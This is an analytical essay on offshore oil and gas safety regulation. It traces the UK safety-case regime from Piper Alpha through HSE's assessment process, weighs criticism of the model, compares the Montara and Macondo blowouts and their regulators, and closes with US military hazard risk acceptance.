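At first the offshore industry had hardly any safety law. Licences issued from 1964 required companies to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an Institute of Petroleum code. The BP-operated drilling rig Sea Gem sank in December 1965, killing 13 people. An inquiry called for a statutory code with credible penalties, even though it thought the industry so complex that generalisations "could well be both inapt and dangerous". Parliament passed an Act in 1971, and officials then spent most of the decade writing the regulations. The first substantive health and safety regulations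 appeared in 1976. The rules on well control, meant to stop oil and gas from bursting out of a well, came last, in 1980, about four years after Piper Alpha began producing.

### Why Cullen rejected the old regime

When Piper Alpha burned, it was subject to both the general duty, which the government had extended offshore in 1977, and the older detailed regulations. The Department of Energy, which also licensed oil production, enforced both through its Petroleum Engineering Division. The Division sent inspectors offshore, and each platform also needed a certificate of fitness from an approved body such as Lloyd's Register. A government committee reviewed these arrangements in 1980 and left them largely unchanged. Two of its members dissented, warning of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry.

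Platforms use written permits to tell each shift which equipment is under repair. The disaster began on 6 July 1988, when this system broke down between shifts on Piper Alpha and workers started equipment before its maintenance was finished. Gas escaped and exploded, disabling the emergency systems, including fire control. Two neighbouring platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire. The public inquiry found that Piper Alpha's manager took "no initiative in an attempt to save life".

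A surveyor inspecting a platform for a certificate of fitness could not have found most of this, because an inspection can confirm that a pump is sound but not that the night shift will know when the day shift has left a repair unfinished.

Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that the operator, Occidental, had taken a superficial attitude to major emergencies and that its staff often ignored the permit system. The Division's inspections were "superficial to the point of being of little use". Cullen gave several reasons for not responding with better inspectors and more rules. A regulator could not take direct responsibility for managing safety day to day. Detailed rules had encouraged a compliance mentality, in which people satisfied the rule and looked no further. The rules also dealt better with individual components than with the dangers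 that arise when components interact.

The point about interaction is the most persuasive, since the explosion on Piper Alpha destroyed the systems meant to fight the fire that followed. The disaster is weaker evidence against detailed rules in general, because almost any set of laws would have worked badly under the conditions at the time. The operator ignored its own procedures, the inspectors checked little, and the government relied on the same department to promote both safety and production.

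The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. HSE replaced the Petroleum Engineering Division as the offshore safety regulator, and from 1992 new regulations required a safety case for every installation. The inquiry also recommended that each platform have a temporary refuge, where the crew could survive until they escaped. Some fixed rules stayed in force, as Cullen had intended. It had taken two major accidents in the North Sea to make industry and government examine the shortcomings of their rules. Barrell (1992), who then headed HSE's Offshore Safety Division, observed that it often takes a major accident to prompt such a review.

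### From design to decision

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, HSE enforces it jointly with the government's offshore environmental regulator.

The process starts when the operator sends the regulator a notification describing the platform's design, early enough that the design can still be changed. The regulator must either comment or state that it has no comments, and the operator must take any comments into account in the safety case. The platform's design does not need approval at this stage, unlike an airliner's.

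The operator then sends in the full safety case, normally at least six months before the platform starts work. It must demonstrate that:

- its management system will ensure compliance with safety law and proper control of contractors;
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed those risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

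HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006 for the previous version of the regulations, explains what makes a demonstration convincing. In a made-up example, an operator considers the risk of a leak from a compressor on a gas platform. It estimates how often a leak could happen and how far an explosion would reach. The platform already has gas detectors and a valve that cuts off the supply, and the operator looks for further measures. It chooses to fit a faster valve and move a nearby workshop, because both are cheap for the safety they add. It rejects a second blast wall, which would cost 50 times its estimated benefit. The safety case records the rejected wall as well as the new valve, so HSE can question the choice.

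Since 2006 the operator has not had to demonstrate separately that it meets the ALARP test. It must show that it will comply with safety law, which includes the ALARP duty in the 1974 Act. HSE says in the assessment principles that the change did not lower the standard.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out who does what after a safety case arrives. The regulator has 180 days to decide on a case for a production platform and 90 days for other installations, such as drilling rigs. In the first 15 days, a manager reads the case and can return it if it has little prospect of acceptance. The regulator then gives written instructions on what to assess to specialists in fields such as fire, wells, structures and human factors. The specialists must follow these instructions and need not reassess anything the regulator has accepted before.

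When a specialist finds a problem, the operator must answer it formally, and the specialist can send the answer back if it is inadequate. About halfway through a production platform's assessment, the assessment manager checks whether the work is on schedule. The regulator can extend the deadline only if the operator agrees. The specialists' reports then go into a recommendation, and a separate official decides whether to accept the case in the last five days. HSE's *Delegated Authority* limits this power to people who permanently hold one of two management posts. Someone covering for a manager can approve a specialist's report but cannot accept the case. A particular official is therefore responsible for each acceptance, whereas the House committee could not establish who was responsible for the FAA's decision to keep the 737 MAX flying after the first crash.

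### What the official is signing

When HSE accepts a safety case, it accepts that the approach described is capable of controlling the risk, not that it will succeed. Under the regulations, acceptance can hardly mean more, because the operator may rely on measures that it "will" take and must supply only the details it can reasonably be expected to have at the time. Nobody can yet observe how the crew will run a platform six months before it starts work.

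In the compressor example, HSE might accept that a valve closing within 30 seconds would keep an explosion away from the living quarters, and that the operator has a sensible plan for maintaining the valve. Whether it still closes that quickly three years later depends on the operator.

There is a good argument for HSE's narrower meaning of acceptance, though it could look like a way for HSE to avoid blame. The narrower meaning gives an operator less of a defence after an accident. If acceptance meant that the platform was safe, the operator could cite it, much as Japanese power companies could say that they had kept to the government's standards.

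Once HSE accepted a safety case under the 1992 regulations, the operator had to follow the procedures in it, and breaking them could be a crime. The operator in effect wrote some of the law that applied to it, which gave it a reason to promise less. HSE's challenge is therefore most valuable where an operator has promised little. An assessor who only checks that the operator can keep its promises will miss the ones it should have made.

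### After acceptance

HSE cannot constantly monitor a platform's equipment, so the law requires the operator to have an independent verifier check it. The operator must list the platform's "safety and environmental-critical elements", which are the parts whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident and the parts meant to prevent or limit one. The verifier comments on the list, examines and tests the equipment, and reports on what needs fixing. The operator must act on the reports and record any reservations the verifier has about the verification scheme. The verifier may not examine anything it has been responsible for. A similar scheme covers wells.

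The weakness is that the verifier works for the operator's scheme and reports its findings to the operator. According to HSE, the regulations place no duties on the verifier, although inspectors can examine its work when they inspect the operator. Boeing's authorised representatives had a comparable conflict of interest. The offshore verifier is somewhat better placed, since it cannot check its own work or make findings in the regulator's name, but it still has a reason to soften its doubts if it wants to keep the operator as a client.

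The safety case is supposed to be what Cullen called a living document, which the operator revises as the platform changes. At first the operator had to resubmit it for acceptance every three years. HSE found that each round achieved less than the one before and that companies increasingly complained of bureaucracy, so regulations in 2005 replaced resubmission with a "thorough review" at least every five years.

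The operator carries out this review itself. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* advises the operator to include people who do not run the platform or maintain the safety case, and to consult the crew's safety representatives. The reviewers should ask whether the original demonstrations still hold and how new knowledge could improve them. The operator sends HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. HSE can order an extra review, for instance if it suspects the safety case no longer describes the platform accurately. When the operator makes a significant change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change.

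A platform could therefore run for decades after a single full assessment if the law stayed the same. As with the 737, a series of acceptable changes could add up to a platform that nobody has examined as a whole. The five-year review should catch this, but the operator decides how thorough the review is.

The remaining check is inspection, which HSE and its environmental partner plan each year for every operator. Inspectors go offshore and compare a sample of the operator's practices with the safety case.

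These inspections have provided some of the best evidence about how the system works. Between 2000 and 2004, HSE's inspectors became concerned that offshore equipment was deteriorating. They then examined about 100 installations, and HSE published the results in 2007. According to Paterson's summary, the main structures and the equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. Maintenance varied widely, even between platforms belonging to the same company, and operators had trouble tracking which equipment was defective or overdue for work. People across the industry poorly understood how the decay of less critical equipment could affect safety systems in a major accident.

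All this happened even though every installation had to have an accepted safety case. HSE thought that engineers had lost influence within oil companies, and that the senior managers setting budgets did not adequately understand what it meant to operate with degraded safety equipment. Paterson infers that the engineers had lost it to finance staff. This is a problem for the view that operators should accept the risk because they know most about it, since the engineers may well have understood the risk but did not set the budget. However, HSE found the decay through inspection before it had caused a disaster.

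### Written for the regulator

Operators complain that the safety case has become a document for HSE, with little use on the platform. Practitioners at the Hazards Forum's 2026 meeting objected to the length of these documents. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations*, a review for HSE, had already reported companies' complaints that the documents kept growing and were becoming less usable. One operator said that a whole management system controls major hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read".

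HSE's requirements help to explain the length of safety cases. The assessment principles call for the main arguments to be clear and succinct, but they also require a self-contained document, so an operator cannot refer the reader to another file for an essential part of the case. HSE's specialists use standard templates for more than a dozen subjects, and HSE strongly encourages operators to fill these in because it speeds up the assessment and improves the submissions. The templates are sensible administration, but an operator working through them is answering the assessor's questions. Suzuki made the same complaint about Japan's new nuclear regulator and called the result "homework".

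The 1992 regulations led operators to rely on numerical risk assessment, which often needed outside consultants. Using consultants can distance managers from the assessment of the risks they accept. HSE later urged companies to make sure that managers took responsibility for the assessment.

The paperwork is also expensive. Moving 320 installations to the 2015 regulations cost about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 each, and the regulator charged about £8,000 more per installation. Most of Burger's respondents thought the new regulations had brought "minimal improvements".

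Yet few of them wanted to abandon safety cases. In Burger's surveys, 20 of 21 people from the industry, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to manage major hazards offshore. The groups were small and made up of people who write, use or enforce safety cases, many of whom have never worked under any other system. Still, the safety representatives have less reason than the others to defend the paperwork, because they live on the platforms.

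A long safety case does no harm if engineers need the detail and the crew can learn the important parts some other way. But writing it may use up the time of people who should be looking for hazards, and nobody appears to have measured how much.

### Whether other countries should copy it

After the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a US presidential commission recommended something similar to the North Sea safety case. This started a dispute about whether the British model works and whether it would work elsewhere.

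Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, supports the safety case model in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012) but warns against copying only the document. He lists five things a working regime needs. The operator must manage hazards systematically, involve its workers, and argue its case to a regulator that can refuse it. The regulator must be competent, independent and well funded, and the law must impose a general duty to reduce risk. By his account, the United States had systematic hazard management and worker involvement but lacked the other three.

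The general duty matters because it gives the regulator leverage when no specific rule fits. Hopkins gives the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where American officials wanted old relief valves to meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommendation and that most refineries did not comply with it. Under a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, the argument would have been about whether better valves were worth having. The duty is vague, but Hopkins reports that HSE has moved from elaborate cost-benefit calculations towards judging operators against good industry practice, which limits their freedom to choose their own level of acceptable risk.

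The most demanding condition is a skilled regulator. Inspectors have to understand how accidents happen and talk to a company's risk managers as equals, so governments must pay them far more than regulators usually earn. Inspectors should also check on site that each control in the safety case is in place and working. Hopkins quotes the head of the American offshore regulator, who planned to do "very few audits ourselves" under its new rules so that companies would not rely on the government. Hopkins argues that a safety case may be worthless without such scrutiny. He gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case no outside regulator had challenged.

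This argument risks being circular, because if safety cases work only with a good regulator, their supporters can blame any failure on a bad one. Hopkins partly avoids this, because a country can check its inspectors' pay, qualifications and number of audits before anything goes wrong. A harder problem is that a skilled, well-paid and independent regulator would probably improve almost any system. Britain changed its regulator and its form of regulation at about the same time, so its experience cannot show how much each contributed.

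Hopkins's case for worker involvement is less developed. Involving workers makes sense in principle, since the people who use the permits know when colleagues are ignoring them. But unions often complain that companies consult them only as a formality, and a safety representative who sees a long document late in the process can do little with it. Burger found general support for a legal right to report safety concerns confidentially, and such reports might reveal more than formal consultation.

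Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argued in the 2011 paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that few rigorous studies had tested safety cases and that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Wilkinson replied point by point in a review of the paper. Wilkinson had regulated North Sea platforms for HSE and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so the reply is partly a defence of Wilkinson's own work.

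Wilkinson and Leveson agree about the evidence more than the tone of the review suggests. Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave no source for a remark about high accident rates offshore, but concedes that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are too rare to show a trend, and minor injuries are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. Wilkinson relies instead on a 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. In some companies, writing a safety case was the first time anyone had thought about the operation in such a structured way. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* also found a positive effect on how companies managed safety, though it attributed part of this to the industry's own efforts after Piper Alpha.

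This is decent evidence that safety cases changed what companies did, but much weaker evidence that they prevented disasters. A 2006 study of the equivalent British rules for chemical plants, which Hopkins cites, found "no direct evidence" of a lower risk of major accidents, though no such evidence had been expected. Wilkinson has argued elsewhere that governments cannot wait for historians to settle the matter. That was a good reason for Britain to act in 1990, when its old regime had plainly failed, but it is a weaker reason for another country to replace a regime that works tolerably well.

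Confirmation bias is the more serious criticism of safety cases, because whoever writes one must argue for a conclusion that the operator badly wants to reach. Someone who sets out to show that a platform is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Wilkinson accepts this and replies that it is why Britain and Australia insist that the regulator challenge the safety case rigorously.

The answer is correct but incomplete, because HSE's specialists begin with the operator's account and assess the parts they have been told to assess. They are well placed to find a weak argument about a compressor leak. If the operator has overlooked a hazard, the specialists have to think of it themselves, and a long, confidently written document may make that harder. An assessor could reduce the problem by listing, before opening the safety case, the ways in which such a platform might kill its crew. Wilkinson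 points out that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe.

Leveson also compared offshore platforms with American nuclear submarines, which the navy keeps safe with more prescriptive rules. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs the submarines, which belong to a few similar classes, whereas many companies run the platforms, which differ greatly. This is a fair reply, and it suggests that fixed rules may suit equipment that varies little between platforms.

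Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, made a more political objection in 2011. According to Paterson, she argued that BP's familiarity with safety cases in the North Sea had contributed to the attitude to risk it showed in the Gulf of Mexico. This is hard to establish, because BP worked under detailed American rules in the Gulf, and the British system could have affected its conduct there only through the company's habits. A persuasive argument would have to compare BP with other companies that work in both places.

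Leveson shares the broader suspicion that safety cases are popular because they suit the industry. Burger's review gives this some support, describing the regime as one that the British oil and gas industry "helped design and implement" and is broadly happy with. Wilkinson answers that safety cases are neither cheap nor easy, and that they came from a judge's inquiry into 167 deaths, not from lobbying. But the system's origin does not show who benefits from it now, and established companies may like an expensive system that they already know how to use. The decline in maintenance that HSE reported in 2007 is better evidence for the critics than anything BP did in the Gulf, because it suggests that British operators used some of their freedom to save money at the expense of safety.

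Paterson takes that decline seriously but asks what critics would put in place of safety cases. In the 1970s the industry was already too complex for officials to write adequate rules, and it has grown more complex since. Paterson proposes that the regulator concentrate on whatever the industry is failing to see, and calls this a "much more straightforward demand" than writing detailed rules for everything.

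TEPCO, Boeing and FirstEnergy all employed capable engineers, yet their regulators failed to act in time on what the companies had missed or ignored. In 2011 a House of Commons committee judged the British offshore regime superior to the American one but worried that the industry was still responding to disasters instead of anticipating them. A regulator may need fewer staff to find what operators have overlooked than to write a complete rulebook, but those staff must be more skilled. Governments can also combine safety cases with fixed rules for a few well-understood dangers, as Britain does.

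Paterson does not recommend copying the British system wholesale, and Hopkins doubted that the United States could adopt it. Parts of it would probably need a new law from a divided Congress. The White House also expects regulators to show in numbers that a new regulation's benefits exceed its costs, which is very difficult when the benefit is preventing a disaster.

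## The Montara and Macondo blowouts

After Piper Alpha, Australia followed Britain in replacing detailed offshore rules with goals, while the United States kept its rules. Australia and the United States then each had their worst offshore blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well. Australia's was at the Montara field in August 2009, and the United States' was at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. In both cases the regulator had taken less than an hour and a half to approve an unusual way of sealing the well.

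Oil and gas in a reservoir are under high pressure, so drillers normally keep at least two barriers between the reservoir and the open air. The first is usually cement at the bottom of the well. Others include cement plugs higher up and drilling mud, a fluid heavy enough to hold the oil down. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well, can close it in an emergency. At both wells the crews had removed or never installed the other barriers, and were relying on bottom cement that had failed.

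### One cap missing, one removed

PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai oil company, ran the Montara field, about 250 kilometres off Australia's north-west coast. In March 2009 it suspended a well called H1, sealing it so that the rig could leave and return later to finish the work. *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) found that plugs and valves failed during the cementing, and that the crew pumped in too much fluid behind the cement, which probably ruined it. Nobody tested the cement as the company's own standards required. The daily drilling reports recorded the trouble, but senior staff did not understand what the reports meant.

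The company had planned to fit two caps as backup. It fitted one without testing it in place, and left the other off because it was convenient to park the blowout preventer on the well instead. The caps' manufacturer told the inquiry that they were not intended to stop a blowout. Key staff also thought the fluid left in the well would hold the oil down, but nobody was monitoring the fluid, and it was too light to meet the company's standards.

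When the rig returned in August, the crew found that threads under the missing cap had corroded. They took off the remaining cap to clean the threads, and the company's well construction manager decided not to put it back. The rig then moved to another well on the same platform, taking the blowout preventer with it. H1 blew out 15 hours after the crew removed the cap. All 69 people on board escaped, but oil and gas flowed into the Timor Sea for more than ten weeks.

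### Approved in thirty minutes

Australia's specialist safety regulator, NOPSA, assessed safety cases for rigs and platforms but did not examine the wells beneath them. The federal resources minister had delegated that job to the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, which had to approve each company's general plan for its wells and then each major step, such as drilling or suspending a well. The standard was "good oilfield practice", which the law defined only as whatever people generally accepted as good and safe.

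Until 2004 the rules were much more specific. A company had to get a satisfactory pressure test after cementing the bottom of a well, tell the regulator if it suspected a faulty cement job, and use cement plugs when it suspended a well. The government replaced all three requirements with the general standard. At H1, PTTEP later failed to test the cement properly, did not report the problem and used caps instead of a plug.

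The Department gave preliminary approval for the caps 30 minutes after the company applied. It had no real experience with them and would have learned that they were unsuitable if it had called the manufacturer. In July 2009 it approved a drilling programme that would leave H1 open to the air for at least 36 hours, with one barrier, while the rig worked on other wells. Borthwick thought the Department should have asked how the company would keep the well safe during that time. Regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would probably have refused approval.

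Effectively one person at the Department did this work, with limited ability to do it. The Department read daily reports from the rig but had no effective programme of audits, and it regarded PTTEP as a good operator. The inquiry later found that none of the five Montara wells met PTTEP's own standards. Borthwick called the Department's supervision a "tick and flick" exercise and its relationship with the company "far too comfortable". When asked at the hearings, a senior manager at the Department agreed with a scathing outside assessment of its evidence.

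In *Northern Territory Submissions on Chapter 3 of the Draft Report* (2010), the Northern Territory government complained about the wording of the draft findings. When the final report came out, its resources minister defended the government in *Statement on Montara Commission of Inquiry Report* (Vatskalis, 2010) by stressing the finding that the practices the government had approved would most likely have prevented the blowout if PTTEP had followed them. Borthwick did find that, and also that the Department's failings had not directly caused the blowout. A proper pressure test would probably have exposed the bad cement in March.

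But that defence depends on the company having done everything right, and a second barrier is there to cover a mistake with the first. H1 blew out after 15 hours with one barrier, and the Department had approved at least 36 hours with one. Even if the company had otherwise kept to the programme, bad cement could easily have caused a blowout.

The federal minister, Martin Ferguson, blamed both the operator and the territory's regulator for not following a regime he considered good, according to Scoop. The regime was somewhat weaker than he suggested. The law forbade a company to continue work on a well with an uncontrolled hazard, but for new hazards the ban apparently applied only once someone had identified them, so a careless company had little reason to look for them. The maximum fine was A$5,500, equal to the cost of 8 to 16 minutes of drilling rig time at A$500,000 to A$1 million a day.

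### Four plans in nine days

Macondo was an exploration well under about 5,000 feet of water. BP was the operator, and its engineers in Houston designed the well. Transocean owned the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and supplied most of its crew, while Halliburton did the cementing. By mid-April 2010 BP had found oil and wanted to seal the well so that a cheaper rig could later prepare it for production.

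*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the report by President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes four versions of BP's plan for plugging the well. On 12 April BP intended to put a cement plug less than 1,000 feet below the seabed, and did not plan to test whether the well leaked inwards. Two days later an engineer emailed a version that included such a test and called for setting the plug while heavy mud still filled the well. BP sent the regulator a third version on 16 April. The fourth reached the rig on the morning of 20 April, the day of the blowout. There is no evidence that anyone at BP formally assessed the risk of these changes.

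In the final version of the plan, the crew would replace 3,300 feet of mud below the seabed with seawater, test the well, replace the mud between the seabed and the rig, and only then set the plug. Seawater weighs 8.6 pounds a gallon and the mud weighed about 14.5, so replacing 3,300 feet of mud took roughly 1,000 pounds per square inch off the pressure holding the oil down, compared with about 300 if the crew had stopped at 1,000 feet. Until the crew set the plug, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the well, because the blowout preventer had to stay open while they worked.

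That cement was doubtful. Halliburton's laboratory had found the mixture, which contained nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, unstable in tests in February and again in April. It prepared the mixture differently for a further test, but may not have had the result before its crew pumped the cement. BP had also used 6 of the devices that keep the steel lining centred in the hole, although 21 gave a better result in Halliburton's model. Fitting the rest would have taken ten hours, and BP's team leader worried that pieces could come loose. One engineer wrote in an email that the team leader "is right on the risk/reward equation", and BP in effect accepted part of the well's residual risk through emails between engineers.

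On the evening of 20 April the crew tested the well by lowering the pressure inside it and watching for oil or gas coming in. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which they should have recognised as a sign that the well was leaking. They attributed it to a "bladder effect", which the National Commission says does not exist, and relied on a reading from a different pipe. They then continued replacing the mud. The explosion killed 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf.

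### The regulator's ninety minutes

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, regulated drilling in the Gulf. Its rules normally required a plug like Macondo's to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP asked to put it 3,300 feet down. The company said it needed the space to install a sleeve that locks the well's steel lining in place, and offered to make the plug longer to compensate.

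An MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The rule allowed exceptions only if they were at least as safe as the normal method, and the National Commission could not establish what the official had done, if anything, to check this. After speaking to BP, the official was persuaded that the sleeve required a plug at the requested depth. BP's own specialist in these sleeves had recommended a plug at about 1,300 feet, using heavier pipe.

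MMS had no rules for several of the other decisions. It did not require the test that the crew misread, or explain how to carry it out. It also had no detailed requirements for testing cement, even though its own researchers had reported in 2007 that cementing problems were among the main causes of blowouts. Its rule on cement height was weaker than BP's own guidelines. MMS required cement to reach 500 feet above the highest oil or gas, while BP's guidelines called for 1,000. BP chose 500 because of a legitimate concern that more cement would press harder on fragile rock, but meeting the legal minimum did not make the well safe.

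The National Commission lists nine decisions that raised the risk at Macondo. Each had a safer alternative, and seven of the decisions saved time. MMS had approved only one of the nine, the depth of the plug. The Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen more risk to save money.

### An agency with something to sell

MMS also earned money from drilling. In 2008 BP paid it a little over $34 million for the right to drill at Macondo. The agency sold leases and collected royalties on the oil, and it also issued permits and inspected the rigs. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the National Commission's view that MMS had, from its creation in 1982, "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

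It is hard to show that this incentive affected the 90-minute approval. The official seems to have sincerely thought the sleeve important, and the National Commission puts more weight on a lack of training. The incentive's effect on the rules is easier to trace. The National Commission's separate volume of recommendations (2011) describes how MMS tried under several administrations to make companies manage their own and their contractors' risks under a documented system. The industry objected, and MMS did not adopt the requirement until September 2010, five months after the blowout. Companies also helped defeat a proposal to collect more data on accidents and near misses.

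MMS was also short of money. Its budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell over about 20 years, while deepwater oil production boomed. The Gulf had 79 reported losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, or between five and six a year, so MMS had plenty of warning of the danger.

### Did the model matter?

The two accidents look more alike than the two regimes do:

| | Montara | Macondo |
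|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Goal-setting | Prescriptive |
| Unusual feature approved | Caps instead of a cement plug | Plug 3,300 feet below the seabed |
| Time taken to approve it | 30 minutes, for preliminary approval | Less than 90 minutes |
| Operator's late decision | To leave the second cap off | To remove the mud before setting the plug |
| Regulator's other interest | Promoting the industry | Selling leases and collecting royalties |

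Each model contributed to its accident. Australia had dropped rules aimed at almost exactly what went wrong at H1. PTTEP broke its own standards, so it might have broken the government's too, but a rule requiring a cement plug would at least have given an overstretched official an easy reason to say no. Borthwick thought the "pendulum may have swung too far" from fixed standards. The American system had the opposite weakness, because it relied on fixed rules that did not cover the most dangerous steps at Macondo.

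But the regulators' competence seems to have mattered more. MMS had a rule about the depth of the plug, but BP asked for an exception, so the official had to decide whether an unfamiliar method was as safe as the usual one. The Northern Territory's official faced much the same question about the caps. Neither seems to have known enough to answer, and neither took the time to find out. A prescriptive regime that allows exceptions still needs officials who can judge safety for themselves.

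The best evidence comes from within Australia, where Victoria and the Northern Territory followed the same goal-setting approach. Victoria's regulator inspected and audited its operators, and examined their drilling plans much more vigorously than the Northern Territory's did. It said it would probably have refused the Montara programme, though this claim is a little suspect because it came after the blowout. Still, the two regulators did work differently, and the type of regime cannot explain the difference.

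Elmer Danenberger, a former head of offshore regulation at MMS, reached a similar view while following the Montara hearings. On 13 April 2010, a week before the Macondo blowout, he wrote that "the regulator cannot be passive in any type of regime". In *Australian Department of Resources, Energy, and Tourism* (2011), a post on his blog Bud's Offshore Energy, he called Macondo "a model operation compared to Montara". Danenberger had spent his career in the American system, but his comparison was fair on the barriers. BP's crew had at least tested the well, though they badly misread the result, while PTTEP had left H1 for months behind cement it had not properly tested.

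Independence is harder to separate from competence. Borthwick criticized the Australian arrangements for mixing regulation with promotion of the industry, so both regulators had a conflict of interest as well as too little expertise. Higher pay might have helped with expertise, since the Northern Territory said it could not compete with oil company salaries. But PTTEP's own well-paid staff had misunderstood the basics of keeping a well shut.

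Even a better regulator might have missed the decisions that mattered most, because both companies changed their plans after getting approval. PTTEP never told the Department that it had found one cap missing or that it was removing the other. BP's final plan differed from the one it had sent to MMS four days earlier, and the crew did not carry out the pressure test as the application described. A requirement to stop and ask before removing the second-last barrier would have been more useful than a longer review months earlier, provided someone competent was available to answer.

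All this rests on two wells that failed. It says nothing about how many blowouts either model prevented.

### The case for a risk-based regime

The National Commission argued for adding a safety case to the existing American rules, mainly because it believed fixed rules could not keep up with changes in drilling. Companies were drilling in deeper water and under higher pressure every few years, and conditions differed from one well to the next. Operators had also handed much of the work to contractors, whom the rules barely covered. A safety case would cover the rig owner and the contractors as well as the operator. The Commission proposed starting with the riskiest areas, including water deeper than 5,000 feet and the Arctic.

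BP normally reviewed a well's initial design and later changes to it, but it had no comparable process for changes to procedures in the last few weeks before the Macondo blowout. Halliburton had test results that BP should have insisted on seeing, and BP's engineers knew of difficulties with the cement but did not tell the crew. A serious safety case would have had to address both the missing review process and the failures to share information.

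Rena Steinzor's objection, which Paterson reports, is still a warning. BP already worked under safety cases in the North Sea, but it did not voluntarily apply the same discipline at Macondo.

A near miss in the North Sea is another reason for caution. In December 2009 the crew of another Transocean rig was replacing mud with seawater, relying on a single barrier that had passed its test. The barrier failed and gas came up, but the crew closed the well in time. The rig was operating under the safety case regime, yet the companies still depended on one barrier. Transocean wrote a warning about the incident, but by the company's own account it never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

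The Commission thought a safety case would also need an independent safety agency, funded by fees on the industry, run by an engineer or similar expert for a fixed term, and paying salaries like those at the NRC. In 2011 the industry's inspection fees covered only about 3 per cent of the regulator's budget. These proposals would probably have improved the old prescriptive regime as well, so it is difficult to say how much the safety case itself would add.

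In Australia's inquiry, Borthwick also wanted to combine goals with fixed requirements, by keeping the existing goals and adding a few firm minimums, above all two tested barriers whenever a well was not producing, and a third in sensitive areas. A company that wanted an exception would have to convince the regulator that its alternative was at least as safe. He also recommended that supervisors assume that pressure to save time and money may well have compromised good practice, rather than assume that companies follow it.

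### What the governments changed

Australia made the more thorough change. Borthwick had called for a single independent regulator for safety, wells and environmental plans, with government departments left to promote the industry. NOPSA became NOPSEMA, which now covers all three areas. In *Montara Commission of Inquiry* (2017), the Australian Government said it had implemented the 92 recommendations it accepted. This is the government's account of its own work, and the count does not show how closely anyone now reads drilling plans. But the main structural reform has lasted, and in 2025 NOPSEMA was still issuing new policies on how to assess safety cases.

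PTTEP kept its licence. An independent review found the company's plan to correct its failings adequate, though Danenberger complained that PTTEP had announced it was going ahead with the field before the government released the result.

The US Interior Department abolished the Minerals Management Service within weeks of the Macondo blowout and divided its work among three bodies, for leasing, revenue and safety. All three stayed in the department. The National Commission considered this an improvement but doubted that it would protect safety officials from pressure to increase production.

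In 2012 Hopkins reported that the safety case was making slow progress, partly because Americans widely misunderstood the idea. A rule that MMS had failed to pass for years now required companies to analyse their hazards, but a company with a poor analysis could still start drilling because the regulator did not have to accept the analysis first. American law also contained a broad duty to keep offshore workplaces free from recognised hazards, but Hopkins calls it a dead letter because nobody had suggested prosecuting BP under it after 11 people died.

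## Military aircraft whose operators accept the risk

Armed forces face less outside challenge than American oil companies, which had to expect inspectors and lawsuits even under the limited reforms that followed Macondo. A military service typically owns the aircraft, sets the safety standard, certifies the design and decides whether to accept the residual risk. It does not need civil type certification, the approval that the FAA gave the 737 MAX. Most of the people on board are its own personnel, flying under orders, and American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries arising from their service.

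It makes sense for the service that operates the aircraft to accept the risk. A civil regulator can judge how likely a gearbox is to fail, but not what a rescue mission is worth or how many people would die attempting it in a slower helicopter. The service is better placed to compare those risks, although it also has the strongest motive to put the mission first.

The American services require a specific official, rather than an outside regulator, to sign for each hazard and accept its risk. The more dangerous the hazard, the more senior the official must be.

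### Who signs for what

The method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers first rate how bad the outcome of a hazard could be. "Catastrophic" means a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Lesser harm is "marginal" or "negligible". The engineers then rate how likely that outcome is, and the two ratings together give a risk level:

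| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it. A high risk goes to the acquisition executive, who oversees all of a service's buying. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The program manager, who runs a single programme, can accept medium and low risks. For high and serious risks, a representative of the equipment's future users must also formally agree. All this should happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

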